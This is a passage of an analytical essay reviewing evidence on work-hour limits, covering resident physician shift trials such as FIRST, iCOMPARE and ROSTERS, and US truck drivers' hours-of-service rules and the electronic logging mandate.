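Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule of long shifts and 100 on the new schedule of shorter ones. The traditional schedule's error rate was therefore 36% higher, and switching to the new schedule reduced errors by 26%. The hospital's press office later confused the two percentages and reported "36 percent fewer" errors. In a companion study of 20 interns, Steven Lockley and colleagues found that the interns slept nearly six hours more per week on the new schedule and had less than half as many lapses of attention during night work.

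As Barger and colleagues point out, the trial was too small to show whether long shifts increased preventable harm to patients. "Serious" errors included near misses, such as a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time, so more serious errors did not necessarily mean more harm. Preventable harm was more common with long shifts, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The hospital also added a doctor when it shortened the shifts. Four doctors shared the work on the new schedule and three on the old one, according to Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*. Three people working 85 hours a week provide 255 hours, and four working 65 provide 260, so patients got about as many hours of a doctor's time as before, from people who had slept more. The trial is a fair test of shortening shifts and paying for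 another doctor, but it provides little evidence about shortening shifts with the same staff, which is what many hospitals did when the rules changed.

### FIRST: surgeons who could stay

The FIRST trial ran from July 2014 to June 2015. Karl Bilimoria of Northwestern University and his colleagues randomly assigned surgery programs to follow all the existing rules or to ignore the limits on shift length and rest between shifts. According to Northwestern University's *Longer Shifts for Surgical Residents are Safe for Patients* (2016), the trial covered 4,330 residents and 138,691 patients. The rate of death or serious complications within 30 days of an operation was almost the same in the two groups.

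Bilimoria argues for long shifts because they reduce handoffs. A resident who has to leave during an operation, or while a patient is unstable, passes the patient to someone who knows less about the case. Residents in the flexible group were about half as likely to leave during an operation. This is an advantage for patients and for training, though a limit on shift length could also provide it by allowing exceptions for operations in progress.

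The university also gave a generous summary of residents' well-being, reporting that it was no worse with flexible hours. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, note that residents in the flexible group were less satisfied with their time for rest and saw more harm to their lives outside the hospital. Their overall morale and job satisfaction did not differ significantly from the other group's.

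The trial has another weakness as a test of fatigue. Landrigan and colleagues point out that most first-year surgical residents spend less than half their time in the operating room. Experienced surgeons supervise them there, so the residents' fatigue may have little effect on whether patients survive. The American Board of Surgery, the American College of Surgeons and the ACGME paid for the trial. All three had a stake in the rules, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

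### iCOMPARE and its margin

iCOMPARE asked the same question about internal medicine, which treats conditions such as heart failure and pneumonia without surgery, in the academic year 2015–2016. People sometimes credit it with the ACGME's decision to drop the 16-hour limit, but it reported its results on deaths in 2019, two years after the change. FIRST came out in time.

Both trials used a noninferiority design. In an ordinary trial, researchers try to show that two policies differ. If they fail, the policies may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. In a noninferiority trial, researchers decide in advance on a margin, which is how much worse the new policy could be and still be acceptable. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference and declare the new policy "noninferior" if even the unfavorable end of the interval falls short of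 the margin.

In iCOMPARE the margin was one percentage point of mortality within 30 days among older patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program. In the programs with flexible hours, mortality was 12.6% in the year before the trial and 12.5% during it. In the programs that kept the standard limits, it fell from 12.7% to 12.2%. Mortality fell by about 0.4 points less with flexible hours. The upper limit of the confidence interval for this difference was 0.93 points, just under the one-point margin, so flexible hours passed.

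The same data would have failed the test with a margin of 0.9 percentage points. The results are compatible with no difference, but also with almost one additional death per 100 patients. In *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, Landrigan and Czeisler (2019) called the one-point margin unreasonable because it would have accepted a rise in mortality from 12.5% to 13.5%. Many of these patients were old and very ill, and would have died whatever an intern did. If a doctor's mistake were decisive in one death in ten, fatal mistakes would have to increase by 80% to raise mortality by one point.

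Hopkins, in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, puts the noninferiority margin at 2,646 additional deaths and argues that longer shifts should have had to be shown to be better, not merely acceptable. A noninferiority design makes most sense when the new policy has another benefit, such as lower cost or fewer side effects, that justifies a small loss. Hersh, Walter and Abberegg (2019), in *Use of Mortality as an Endpoint in Noninferiority Trials*, describe the ethical difficulty when the loss is measured in deaths, which is that someone has to decide how many to accept in exchange for the benefit. In iCOMPARE, the benefit was mainly easier scheduling, fewer handoffs and perhaps better training.

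iCOMPARE could not have tested a much stricter margin. Shea and colleagues calculated that they needed 58 programs to test a margin of one point. Halving the margin would have roughly quadrupled that number, to about 230, but only 179 programs in the country met the criteria and only 63 joined. This is a good reason for the wide margin, but the result still can't rule out an effect on deaths that most patients would care about.

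Flexible hours did not meet the test for two secondary outcomes, readmission within 30 days and unusually long hospital stays. The trial could not rule out that these outcomes worsened by more than the margin, but this doesn't prove that they got worse.

### The same 80 hours in both groups

FIRST and iCOMPARE compared two ways of scheduling residents' shifts within an 80-hour week. Both trials are often cited as evidence that residents' hours are safe, but they can't show this because both groups kept the 80-hour week. If 80-hour weeks cause deaths, they would have done so in both groups, without affecting the difference between them. Both groups also kept the average of one day off in seven and the limit on overnight call to no more than every third night.

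The trials also compared scheduling rules rather than the hours residents worked. Programs in the flexible group could schedule longer shifts but did not have to. Shea and colleagues say they were testing the policy change, however each program applied it. According to Hopkins, programs made little use of 28-hour shifts. Such limited use would count against the new policy in a trial designed to find a difference, but it helps the policy in a noninferiority trial, because two groups that do nearly the same thing will have nearly the same results.

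*Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (Basner, Asch and colleagues, 2019) measured how much 398 interns at 12 of the iCOMPARE programs slept. For two weeks, the interns wore activity monitors and took a short version of the vigilance test each morning. They averaged 6.85 hours of sleep a day with flexible hours and 7.03 with standard hours. The difference of about 11 minutes was within the noninferiority margin of half an hour. Self-rated sleepiness was also noninferior with flexible hours.

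The trial did not establish whether interns with flexible hours were as alert as the others. They averaged 0.3 fewer lapses per test, but the confidence interval extended to 1.6 more lapses, beyond the limit of one more lapse that the trial had set for counting them as equally alert.

A two-week average also hides the hours that matter most. Long explains in *Do Longer Shifts Affect Residents' Sleep or Patient Safety?* that interns in the flexible programs slept over an hour less when on call and caught up on their days off. Interns in both groups were less alert during and after extended shifts. The average suggests that flexible hours did not add much sleep debt, but catching up on sleep later does not help the patients an intern sees at the end of a night on call.

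### ROSTERS: more sleep and more errors

ROSTERS was a larger attempt to repeat the Boston result, with some of the same researchers. It compared two schedules in six pediatric intensive care units from July 2013 to March 2017. On the old schedule, residents worked 24 hours or more every third or fourth shift, while on the new one they rotated through day and night shifts of no more than 16 hours. Each unit used each schedule for a year, in random order, and the researchers collected data in the last eight months of each year. The residents were in their second year or later, so the rule changes for interns did not affect them.

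Physician observers followed residents for 72,102 hours, nurses searched patients' charts, and pairs of doctors who did not know the hospital or the schedule classified each incident. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

The new schedule reduced fatigue, as intended. Residents slept 52.9 hours a week on it, compared with 49.1 on the old one. The share of days with less than four hours of sleep fell from 25% to 9%, and residents did better on tests of attention. The change was less complete than planned, though. According to *Medical shift work*, a review, 73% of working hours on the new schedule fell in shifts of 16 hours or less, compared with 38% on the old one. The other 27% presumably came from shifts that overran.

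Residents slept more and worked fewer hours on the new schedule, but they made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days against 79.0. The raw rate was 23% higher, and after adjustment for differences between the hospitals and between the two periods, the relative risk was 1.53, with a confidence interval of 1.37 to 1.72.

Results varied widely around the average across the six hospitals. Errors fell by about three-quarters at one hospital and hardly changed at two. At the other three they rose, with relative risks of 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90. Shorter shifts alone are unlikely to explain such different results, so something else must have differed between the hospitals or changed along with the schedule.

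The ROSTERS researchers spent a year looking for the cause of the error rates. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, they first suspected the schedule itself, then examined the number of patients per resident, which had risen from 6.7 on the old schedule to 8.8 on the new one. Unlike the Boston trial, ROSTERS did not provide for an additional doctor, and each hospital had worked out its own way of staffing the new schedule.

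Shorter hours probably account for only part of the rise in workload. Residents' weekly hours fell by about 10%, and the units had about 7% more patient-days on the new schedule. Together these changes would add less than a fifth to the workload. The rest must have come from how the hospitals filled their rosters.

### How far to trust the workload explanation

When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the increase in errors disappeared, and in one version of the analysis it became a large decrease (relative risk 0.54). Charles Czeisler, the senior author, overstated this result when he told the hospital's press office that the new schedule was "associated with a 50 percent reduction in medical errors" after adjustment.

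The result depends heavily on a fairly arbitrary choice about how the model represents workload. The relative risk was 0.54 with workload as a continuous number, 0.74 when the researchers sorted it into four groups, and 1.32 with three groups. Depending on the version, the new schedule appears to have cut errors by almost half or raised them by about a third. The researchers called the model unstable and the findings exploratory.

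The results are unstable because the researchers did not record how many patients each resident had on each shift. They calculated one average per hospital for each schedule, which gives only 12 values. Within each hospital, the workload and the schedule changed at the same time, so data from that hospital alone can't separate their effects. The model has to separate them by comparing whether errors rose more in hospitals where the workload rose more. Because there are only six hospitals, a single unusual one can determine the result.

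Randomization doesn't protect this part of the analysis, because it determined only the order of the schedules. Managers decided how many residents to put on the roster. A badly run or underfunded unit might have increased the workload and also made more errors for other reasons. At a single hospital, a new computer system or a few inexperienced nurses in the second year could have had the same effect.

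In the trial, errors that did not involve residents (each unit's total minus the residents' errors) rose by about 60%, from roughly 53 to 84 per 1,000 patient-days, a steeper rise than in the residents' own errors. Neither explanation fits this neatly. Overloaded residents may have stopped catching other people's mistakes. But the observers, who knew which schedule was in use, may also have looked harder for errors on the new one, or some units may have been having a bad year.

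There are still good reasons to take workload seriously. The three hospitals where errors rose had the most patients per resident at the start, and the one where errors fell had the fewest. Czeisler says that workload on the old schedule ranged from four or five patients per resident at one hospital to ten at another. Workload would also explain why errors rose in ROSTERS but fell in the Boston trial, where workload stayed constant. Fatigue can't explain the increase, because the doctors were less tired.

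Evidence from elsewhere is limited. In a British study of almost 50,000 intensive care patients, the number of patients per senior doctor was associated with deaths in the hospital. But Terzi, Thiery and colleagues (2025), in *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, conclude that the link between this ratio and patients' outcomes is not well established, and that mortality seems to change only at extreme ratios.

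The most useful finding from ROSTERS is probably that hospitals that shortened shifts without providing enough additional staff recorded more serious errors, even though their doctors slept more. That comparison is randomized and needs no adjustment for workload. The trial provides only suggestive evidence on whether the same hospitals would have had fewer errors with more residents. A better test would randomly assign units to shorten shifts, add a doctor, do both or do neither.

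Policymakers have had to act without such a test. The French guideline from Terzi and colleagues recommends no more than 16 consecutive hours in intensive care, although French law allows 24. It also proposes at most six beds per doctor during the day. The panel graded the evidence for the 16-hour limit as high, which is hard to reconcile with the ROSTERS results. It relied on expert opinion for the bed limit, but recommending the two limits together is sensible. In Israel, a 2023 pilot shortened residents' shifts from 26 hours to between 19 and 21 in some hospitals. Daitch and colleagues report that some of these hospitals returned to 24-hour shifts because they lacked enough staff, money or supervision.

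### What handoffs cost

Information can get lost in the extra handoffs that shorter shifts create. The night doctor may not know that a patient reacted badly to a drug that morning, or that a test result is due at midnight. In a 1994 study of one Boston hospital, Laura Petersen and colleagues found that preventable harm was more likely while a doctor from another team was covering for the patient's own doctor.

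In ROSTERS, handoffs increased by only about a quarter. Shift changes are a poor guide to the number of handoffs, because even on the old schedule most residents went home in the evening and passed their patients to whoever was staying overnight. The increase in handoffs was similar at all six hospitals, while the change in errors ranged from a large fall to a large rise. Handoffs also increased in the Boston trial, where errors fell. Handoffs may have done some harm in both trials, but they don't explain why errors rose at some hospitals and fell at others.

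Hospitals can also make handoffs safer, but they have no comparable technique for making a doctor alert in her 26th hour awake. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a standard handoff method in nine pediatric programs. Residents learned to cover the same points in the same order, including how ill the patient was and what to do if things changed, and the person taking over repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The study compared results before and after the change, with no control group, so other improvements may have contributed, but it suggests that much of the harm from handoffs comes from doing them badly.

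### Why the wider evidence on deaths disagrees

Daitch and colleagues collected 108 studies of shorter shifts, of which only eight were randomized. Across the studies that reported deaths, limiting shifts to 16 hours or less was associated with 16% lower odds of dying within 30 days. But the randomized trials showed essentially no effect, with a pooled relative risk of 1.02 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.05).

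The gap is most likely due to other improvements in medical care over time. Most of the observational studies compared deaths before and after a change in the rules. If hospitals were also getting better at treating heart attacks and infections over those years, fewer patients would have died whatever hours the residents worked, and in a simple comparison the whole improvement would look like an effect of the new limit. Daitch and colleagues tested this by excluding studies that covered more than five years. The apparent benefit of shorter shifts in nonsurgical specialties then disappeared.

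Better-designed observational studies had already found similar results. Shea and colleagues cite analyses of millions of hospital stays that found essentially no change in important outcomes after either the 2003 or the 2011 limits. The pooled figure from the randomized trials is also not very reliable. It implies slightly more deaths if read as the effect of shorter shifts, but in iCOMPARE, mortality during the trial was slightly lower in the group with shorter shifts. Daitch and colleagues rated seven of the eight randomized trials and 95% of the observational studies at high risk of bias.

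Tired doctors may perform worse than rested ones even if the trials found no effect on deaths. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* separates intermediate outcomes, such as errors without consequences, from definitive ones, such as preventable harm and death. A senior resident, a pharmacist and a nurse can each catch an intern's mistake before it reaches the patient, and most mistakes that do reach the patient are not fatal. Shift length could therefore have a large effect on errors but one on mortality that is very hard to detect. These checks depend on the intern's colleagues being alert enough to catch the mistake.

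### What changed for the residents

The evidence that shorter shifts protect residents is stronger than the evidence that they protect patients. Matthew Weaver and colleagues compared what interns reported before and after the 16-hour shift limit of 2011. According to a summary by Daitch and colleagues, car crashes fell by 24%, injuries from needles and other sharp instruments by more than 40%, and lapses of attention by 18%.

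This study also compares injuries over time, so it has the same weakness as the mortality studies. Cars became safer and hospitals adopted needles with built-in guards, which may explain part of the large fall in injuries. The result for crashes is more convincing because a tired driver has no pharmacist or senior colleague to catch an error, and because it fits the earlier surveys, in which the same interns crashed more often after extended shifts than after shorter ones.

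In a survey of 290 residents in ROSTERS, those on shorter shifts slept more but rated their work and the quality of their education lower. Perhaps they saw less of how patients' illnesses developed overnight. They also had more patients each, so we can't tell from the trial whether they disliked the shifts or the workload. Outside the trials, Daitch and colleagues found that shorter hours generally made residents happier with their personal lives and had mixed effects on how many operations trainee surgeons performed.

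### Hours that residents do not report

All of these limits depend on residents recording their own hours, and residents have good reasons to underreport them. If a program breaks the rules too often, the ACGME can put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation, which would hurt the residents, who need to finish an accredited program. A resident who reports 95 hours may also have to explain to her supervisor why she couldn't finish her work in 80. Many residents stay late because a patient needs them, and don't consider it a violation worth reporting.

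Anonymous surveys suggest that breaking the limits and misreporting hours are both common. Landrigan and colleagues collected monthly reports from interns across the country in the year after the 2003 limits took effect, and 84% reported at least one month that broke the rules. In *Compliance and Falsification of Duty Hours* (2013), a later survey of more than 6,000 residents by Brian Drolet and colleagues, roughly two in five admitted to falsely reporting their hours. People who feel strongly about the subject may be more likely to respond to such surveys, so the true share could be lower.

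False reporting of hours weakens any comparison of policies. If interns in the standard group of iCOMPARE stayed for 19 hours and wrote down 16, the two groups were more alike than their recorded hours suggested, which again made it easier to pass a noninferiority test. False reporting could also explain part of the disappointing record of the 2003 and 2011 limits, since a rule that people ignore is unlikely to prevent harm. ROSTERS is less exposed to this problem because residents kept diaries for the researchers under a legal guarantee of confidentiality, wore monitors that recorded their sleep, and had an observer beside them for much of the time.

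## Truck drivers' hours: what happened when the rules changed

Like medical residents, American truck drivers recorded their own hours for decades and had good reason to falsify them, so researchers studying whether hours limits prevented crashes couldn't be sure that drivers were following them. In December 2017, the government began requiring a device in the cab that records driving time automatically. Violations of the hours rules fell sharply, but crashes apparently did not, and drivers at small companies seem to have started driving faster.

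### The current limits

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck and bus safety, limits the hours of roughly three million drivers. According to FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a driver carrying freight may drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. All of that driving must fall within 14 hours of coming on duty, and time spent eating, napping or waiting at a warehouse normally counts toward the 14 hours. After eight hours of driving, he must stop driving for at least half an hour. He may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight days if his company operates every day of the week.

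Taking 34 consecutive hours off, known as a restart, sets the weekly count back to zero, so a driver can average more hours a week than the weekly cap suggests. A driver who works 14 hours a day reaches 70 hours at the end of the fifth day, 110 hours after he began. After 34 hours off, he can start again exactly six days after his first start. Seventy hours every six days averages nearly 82 hours a week.

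The limits also can't control what drivers do before work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) gives the example of a truck driver who hit a stationary limousine bus in New Jersey in June 2014, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four. Like the Colgan pilots, he had traveled a long way to work, driving his own vehicle for 12 hours from his home in Georgia before coming on duty in Delaware.

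### The changes of 2003 and 2013

Before 2003, drivers could drive for 10 hours, take eight hours off and start again. Someone on that schedule started a shift every 18 hours, so he worked and slept at different times each day. The 2003 rule raised the minimum time off to 10 hours and introduced the 14-hour window. The two add up to 24 hours, so a driver who uses the whole window can start at the same time every day. But the rule also raised the driving limit from 10 hours to 11 and introduced the restart.

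Drivers probably slept more as a result. The Congressional Research Service reports that studies before the change found drivers sleeping just over five hours a night on average, while one study afterward found 6.28 hours. The comparison is rough because different researchers studied different drivers, but a gain of about an hour is plausible given that the minimum time off rose by two hours. A gain that size matters, since volunteers in the Pennsylvania experiment who slept about 5.5 hours a night got steadily worse for two weeks.

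It is much harder to say whether the 2003 rule prevented crashes, because it increased both required rest and permitted driving time, and field studies have reached different conclusions about how dangerous the 11th hour is. National totals don't settle the question either. Fatal crashes involving large trucks and buses fell during the 2008–2009 recession, when there was less freight to carry, and then rose by 40% between 2009 and 2017.

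FMCSA next tried to tighten the weekly limit. Its 2011 final rule, *Hours of Service of Drivers*, allowed only one restart every 168 hours (one week). Each restart had to include two periods from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m., so that drivers got two nights of rest. The rule also introduced the half-hour break. The agency had wanted to cut the driving limit back to 10 hours, but it kept 11 because it could not definitively show that the shorter limit would do more good overall.

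The restart conditions took effect in July 2013 and affected night drivers most. A day driver who finished at 18:00 on Friday now had to wait until 05:00 on Sunday to start again, one hour later than before. A night driver who finished at 06:00 on Saturday could previously start again at 16:00 on Sunday, but now had to wait until the end of a second night, at 05:00 on Monday. This lengthened the break from 34 hours to 47. The rule was meant to give night drivers more rest because they accumulate the most sleep debt, but parts of the industry objected to the lost flexibility.

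Congress suspended the restart conditions in December 2014. It later said they could return only if a new study found a statistically significant improvement in "all outcomes" related to safety, fatigue, drivers' health and longevity, and work schedules. In March 2017 FMCSA reported that the conditions had not passed, and the old restart rule remained in force. Few safety rules could have passed this test, because a rule would fail if it made drivers less tired but left their schedules no better, or if it improved everything but the study was too small to detect one of the improvements. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether two nights of rest make drivers safer.

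### Electronic logs as a natural experiment

Paper logbooks were so easy to falsify that some people in the industry called them "comic books". In surveys, between 40% and 75% of drivers admitted breaking the hours rules, depending on how the surveys defined a violation. In 2012 Congress ordered FMCSA to require electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when the truck is moving. The requirement took effect on December 18, 2017, and strict enforcement began on April 1, 2018. FMCSA had forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

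The mandate left the hours limits unchanged, so it is a good test of what happens when drivers have to obey limits that many used to ignore. It affected some companies far more than others, because many of the largest had installed the devices years earlier. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used this difference to estimate the mandate's effects. They had data on about four million roadside inspections and on all crashes serious enough for federal records between January 2017 and September 2018.

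According to a University of Arkansas summary, eight large carriers served as the control group. The researchers measured the change in crashes and violations at small carriers, then subtracted the change at the large ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a harsh winter or a national police campaign. It works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the mandate.

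The researchers gave some of the underlying figures in a trade magazine article, MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* The table compares companies of different sizes. An owner-operator is a driver who owns his truck and runs his own business, usually with no other drivers.

| Outcome | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
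| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | 10.6% before the mandate, 6.0% under strict enforcement | Large improvement | Very few before or after |
| Weekly crashes, 2018 against the same months of 2017 | Up 11.6% | Similar rise | Slightly down, possibly by chance |
| Weekly unsafe driving violations, 2018 against 2017 | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |

The fall in hours violations is the clearest result. Owner-operators had an intentional violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel, in 43% fewer inspections under strict enforcement than before the mandate. FMCSA's own figures also fell by more than half in the first year, from 1.19% of inspections to 0.52%, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, though the agency must have defined a violation much more narrowly.

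Unsafe driving violations include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. Among owner-operators, they rose from 248 a week to 356. Had they followed the large carriers' trend, they would have risen to about 264, so the mandate might account for the other 92, an increase of about 35%. The published paper's estimate, which adjusts for other differences, is 26%.

Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a term from criminology. When the authorities watch one kind of offense more closely, people may commit more of another kind. The device makes it harder to drive too long but doesn't stop drivers from speeding.

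### What happened to crashes

Land Line's *A year later, a preliminary study says the ELD mandate hasn’t improved* (2019) gives weekly truck crash totals from an early version of the research. There were 1,717 before the mandate, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Land Line is the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which opposed the mandate, but the figures come from the researchers.

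These totals show very little about the devices, because most of the rise and fall could be due to the weather. The light enforcement period ran from mid-December to the end of March, when roads are often icy, while the strict period ran from April to the start of September. The earlier average covers almost a whole year.

We also can't use the totals to test the government's forecast. Preventing 1,844 crashes a year works out to about 35 a week, or roughly 2% of the weekly total before the mandate. The weekly average moved by about 200 between periods, so a drop of 35 would not be visible in it.

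The comparison between small and large carriers is much more informative, because it uses the same months in both years and has a control group. If long hours had caused many of the small carriers' crashes, their crashes should have fallen the most when their compliance improved. Instead, their crashes rose while large carriers' crashes fell slightly. The early version estimated that the mandate had caused between 2,290 and 3,266 additional crashes a year. The published paper concludes more cautiously that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers and "may have increased".

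That caution seems right, because the study could not measure how many miles each group drove. Demand for trucking was unusually strong in 2018, and if small carriers picked up more of the extra work, they would have had more crashes even if their risk per mile stayed the same. Scott and colleagues adjusted for national freight spending and for new companies in FMCSA's register, but neither measure shows how the extra driving was divided between the groups. New companies may also have hired inexperienced drivers. And the data end five months after strict enforcement began, so they may reflect a period of adjustment.

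There is also some disagreement about speeding. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, the chief executive of the data firm Vigillo says speeding violations across the industry were dramatically lower in the eight months after strict enforcement began than in the eight months before. He credits software, often supplied with the devices, that shows managers how fast a truck is going.

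Both findings could be true, because an industry-wide figure includes large fleets, whose managers can tell drivers to slow down, while owner-operators have no manager watching their speed. Vigillo's analysis had no control group, and its "before" period included more than three months when the mandate was already in force. The academic comparison is more convincing on small carriers, though it counts violations that officers recorded rather than measuring speeds.

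### Why earlier research favored the devices

Before the mandate, several studies found that the devices made trucks safer. One, which FMCSA funded, used records of almost 83,000 crashes and 15.6 billion miles from 11 medium and large carriers. Trucks with electronic logs had an 11.7% lower crash rate and 53% fewer driving-related hours violations than trucks without them. The researchers adjusted for the carrier, the year, the type of route and whether the truck had other safety systems.

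Trucks with devices had only a 5.1% lower rate of crashes that the carriers classed as preventable, so their rate of other crashes must have been lower by more than the overall 11.7%. If the devices worked by keeping drivers rested, they should mainly have reduced crashes that a more alert driver could have avoided. Perhaps trucks with devices also drove on safer roads or at safer times, and the adjustments missed this.

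Even if the devices did help the carriers in the earlier study, the result might not apply to drivers who were required to install them, and they made up most of the millions of drivers in FMCSA's forecast. The carriers in the study had chosen the devices, and a company that does so can also change its dispatching, plan routes around the limits and assign another driver to a late load. An owner-operator who used to rely on a flexible logbook gets the device without any of that help.

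### Six hundred miles against the clock

A driver who is delayed at a loading dock might speed up to make up the time. Suppose he has to cover 600 miles in a day. With the full 11 hours of driving, he needs to average about 55 mph. If he loses four hours at the dock, ten hours of the 14-hour window remain, and the half-hour break leaves 9.5 hours for driving, so he has to average about 63 mph.

The difference is larger on the highway, because a driver can't do much about slow stretches. Suppose 50 of the miles are in towns and heavy traffic, where he averages 25 mph. Those miles take two hours with or without the delay. On an ordinary day he has to average 61 mph over the other 550 miles, but after the delay he has to average 73 mph, which is over the limit for trucks on many roads.

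With a paper logbook, the driver could instead keep to 55 mph, finish 15.5 hours after starting work, and write down that he had started an hour and a half later. He would still have been within the 11-hour driving limit. An electronic log makes this much harder but not impossible. *The Impact of Financial and Non-Financial Work Incentives on the Safety Behavior*, a paper on truck drivers, cites the sociologist Steve Viscelli's finding that drivers still break the limits because they report their own non-driving work. For example, a driver can record time at the dock as rest.

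FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes how a couple, Lisa and Lee Schmitt, lost five hours this way on one trip. They came on duty at 09:00 in Gaylord, Minnesota, to collect a load of eggs. A trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 14:00, and they had to stop driving by 23:00. The trip to Cedar Rapids, Iowa, normally took six hours, and they arrived at 20:30. But if traffic had left them half an hour away at 23:00, they would have had to rest for 10 hours and would have missed their 09:00 appointment. The customer might then have made them wait hours to unload.

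Lee Schmitt admits that drivers used to exceed the limits but says that "99% of the people would go to bed when they were tired". Scott and colleagues made a similar argument in an early version of their research. They argued that drivers know things about the road and their own condition that a rule can't take into account, and that drivers had reason to be especially careful when over the limit, because a crash would have exposed them to serious legal liability. This is probably partly true, since an alert driver half an hour from a safe parking place may do better to keep going. But the laboratory experiments showed that tired people are poor judges of their own impairment, so the drivers who most need a limit may be the least likely to stop.

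The mandate's effect on road safety depends partly on how dangerous tired driving is compared with fast driving. According to the University of Arkansas summary, research has found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes and a much stronger one for unsafe driving. Estimates of the share of crashes involving fatigue range from 1.4%, the lowest figure Land Line cites, to 20%, the upper figure from the Congressional Research Service. A National Academies panel decided in 2016 that no reliable estimate was possible. Police have no test for fatigue, so they are reluctant to list it on a crash report they may have to defend in court. The low estimates are therefore probably too low, and a comparison that relies on them will make hours limits look less useful than they are.

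### Pay by the mile

The calculation assumes that the driver wants to cover all 600 miles. He has a strong reason to, because most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile or by the load. If he keeps to 55 mph after the delay, he ends the day about 80 miles short. At 60 cents a mile, that costs him nearly $50, and his four hours at the dock may also have been unpaid.

Federal law doesn't entitle truck drivers to overtime pay, and FreightWaves reports that warehouses expect them to wait up to two hours unpaid. Because this waiting costs warehouses little, they have little reason to hurry. By one estimate, excessive waiting, which the industry calls detention, costs drivers $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, or about $1,300 to $1,500 each. A 2018 federal study estimated that an extra 15 minutes of waiting was associated with a 6.2% increase in the expected crash rate, but slow warehouses may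 also be in places with more dangerous roads. Waiting could cause crashes by making drivers hurry or by lengthening their day, and the estimate doesn't separate these effects.

Large carriers can avoid some of the waiting because, as Scott pointed out, they often keep spare trailers at their customers' warehouses. A driver drops off an empty trailer, picks up a full one and leaves. A small carrier can't afford the extra trailers, so its driver has to wait while the warehouse loads the truck. This may explain why the same 14-hour window was manageable at one company but led drivers to speed at another.

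Researchers have struggled to test directly whether paying drivers by the mile causes crashes. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) explains that no public data exist on how each carrier pays its drivers. Even with such data, the effect of pay would be hard to isolate, because pay tends to vary with the type of freight and the company's finances, which may themselves affect safety.

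The National Academies analyzed data on 1,365 large trucking companies from 2009 to 2022. Some used only employees and others only owner-operators, who work under contract and earn more per mile because they pay for their own trucks. Companies that used only owner-operators had 32% more violations of the hours rules per inspection. But they had no more unsafe driving violations or fatal crashes, and they had about 5% fewer crashes with injuries.

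This complicates the argument about pay. The owner-operators had stronger financial reasons to keep driving and broke the hours rules more often, but they did not crash more. They may have been more experienced, which the analysis could not measure, or more careful with trucks they owned. They also worked for large companies that could find them loads and plan their routes, unlike the one-truck businesses in the study of the mandate.

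In the same analysis, most of the variation in violations and crashes came from lasting differences between companies rather than changes within them. Companies twice as large had 14% fewer unsafe driving violations per truck. Pay may adjust over time if drivers can no longer make up for lost hours. Paul Marhoefer, a veteran driver, told FreightWaves that he had received seven raises since electronic logs arrived, which he attributed to drivers leaving the industry. One driver's experience is weak evidence, but a study that ended in September 2018 would have missed any such change.

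### Looser rules in 2020

Drivers' complaints about the inflexible clock contributed to the next revision. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) was meant to give drivers more flexibility "without adversely affecting safety". Drivers now had to take their half-hour break after eight hours of driving instead of eight hours on duty, and could spend it on other work, such as unloading. Local drivers who return to base each day got a larger exemption from keeping detailed logs. In unexpected bad weather or traffic, drivers could extend the 14-hour window by two hours. Drivers with a bed in the cab could split their 10 hours off into seven and three; previously, the longer period had to be at least eight.

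FMCSA later compared the period from January 2018 to September 2020 with the following 12 months. *FMCSA: Data Shows Little Effect* (Cullen, 2023), a trade-press article on the agency's report, gives the results. Crashes rose from 5.58 to 5.70 per 100 million vehicle miles and deaths from 0.164 to 0.167, but neither change was statistically significant. The share of inspections that found an hours violation rose from 7.6% to 8.5%, which is surprising because the rules had just become easier to follow.

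The comparison is too weak to show that the changes were safe. The pandemic reduced traffic for part of the first period and disrupted freight in both, and FMCSA had suspended the hours rules for trucks carrying relief supplies. Some companies could also use older recording devices until December 2019, so better detection may explain part of the rise in violations. The changes affected every group of drivers, so there was no control group. The agency said it would be better to compare carriers that used the new options with carriers that didn't, but that it had very little data for this.

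The changes were also modest. They would hardly affect a driver who rarely encounters bad weather and never splits his rest, so even a good study might have found no effect on the national crash rate.

### Pausing the clock

In 2026 FMCSA is preparing to test two larger changes. Under the split duty program, drivers could pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours a day, including while they wait at a loading dock. Under the flexible sleeper berth program, they could split their 10 hours off into two five-hour periods, or one of six hours and one of four. The agency had considered similar ideas several times before. Gallagher reports in *Regulators take another swing at easing trucker work rules* that a group led by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the 2020 version of the clock pause "dangerous and reckless".

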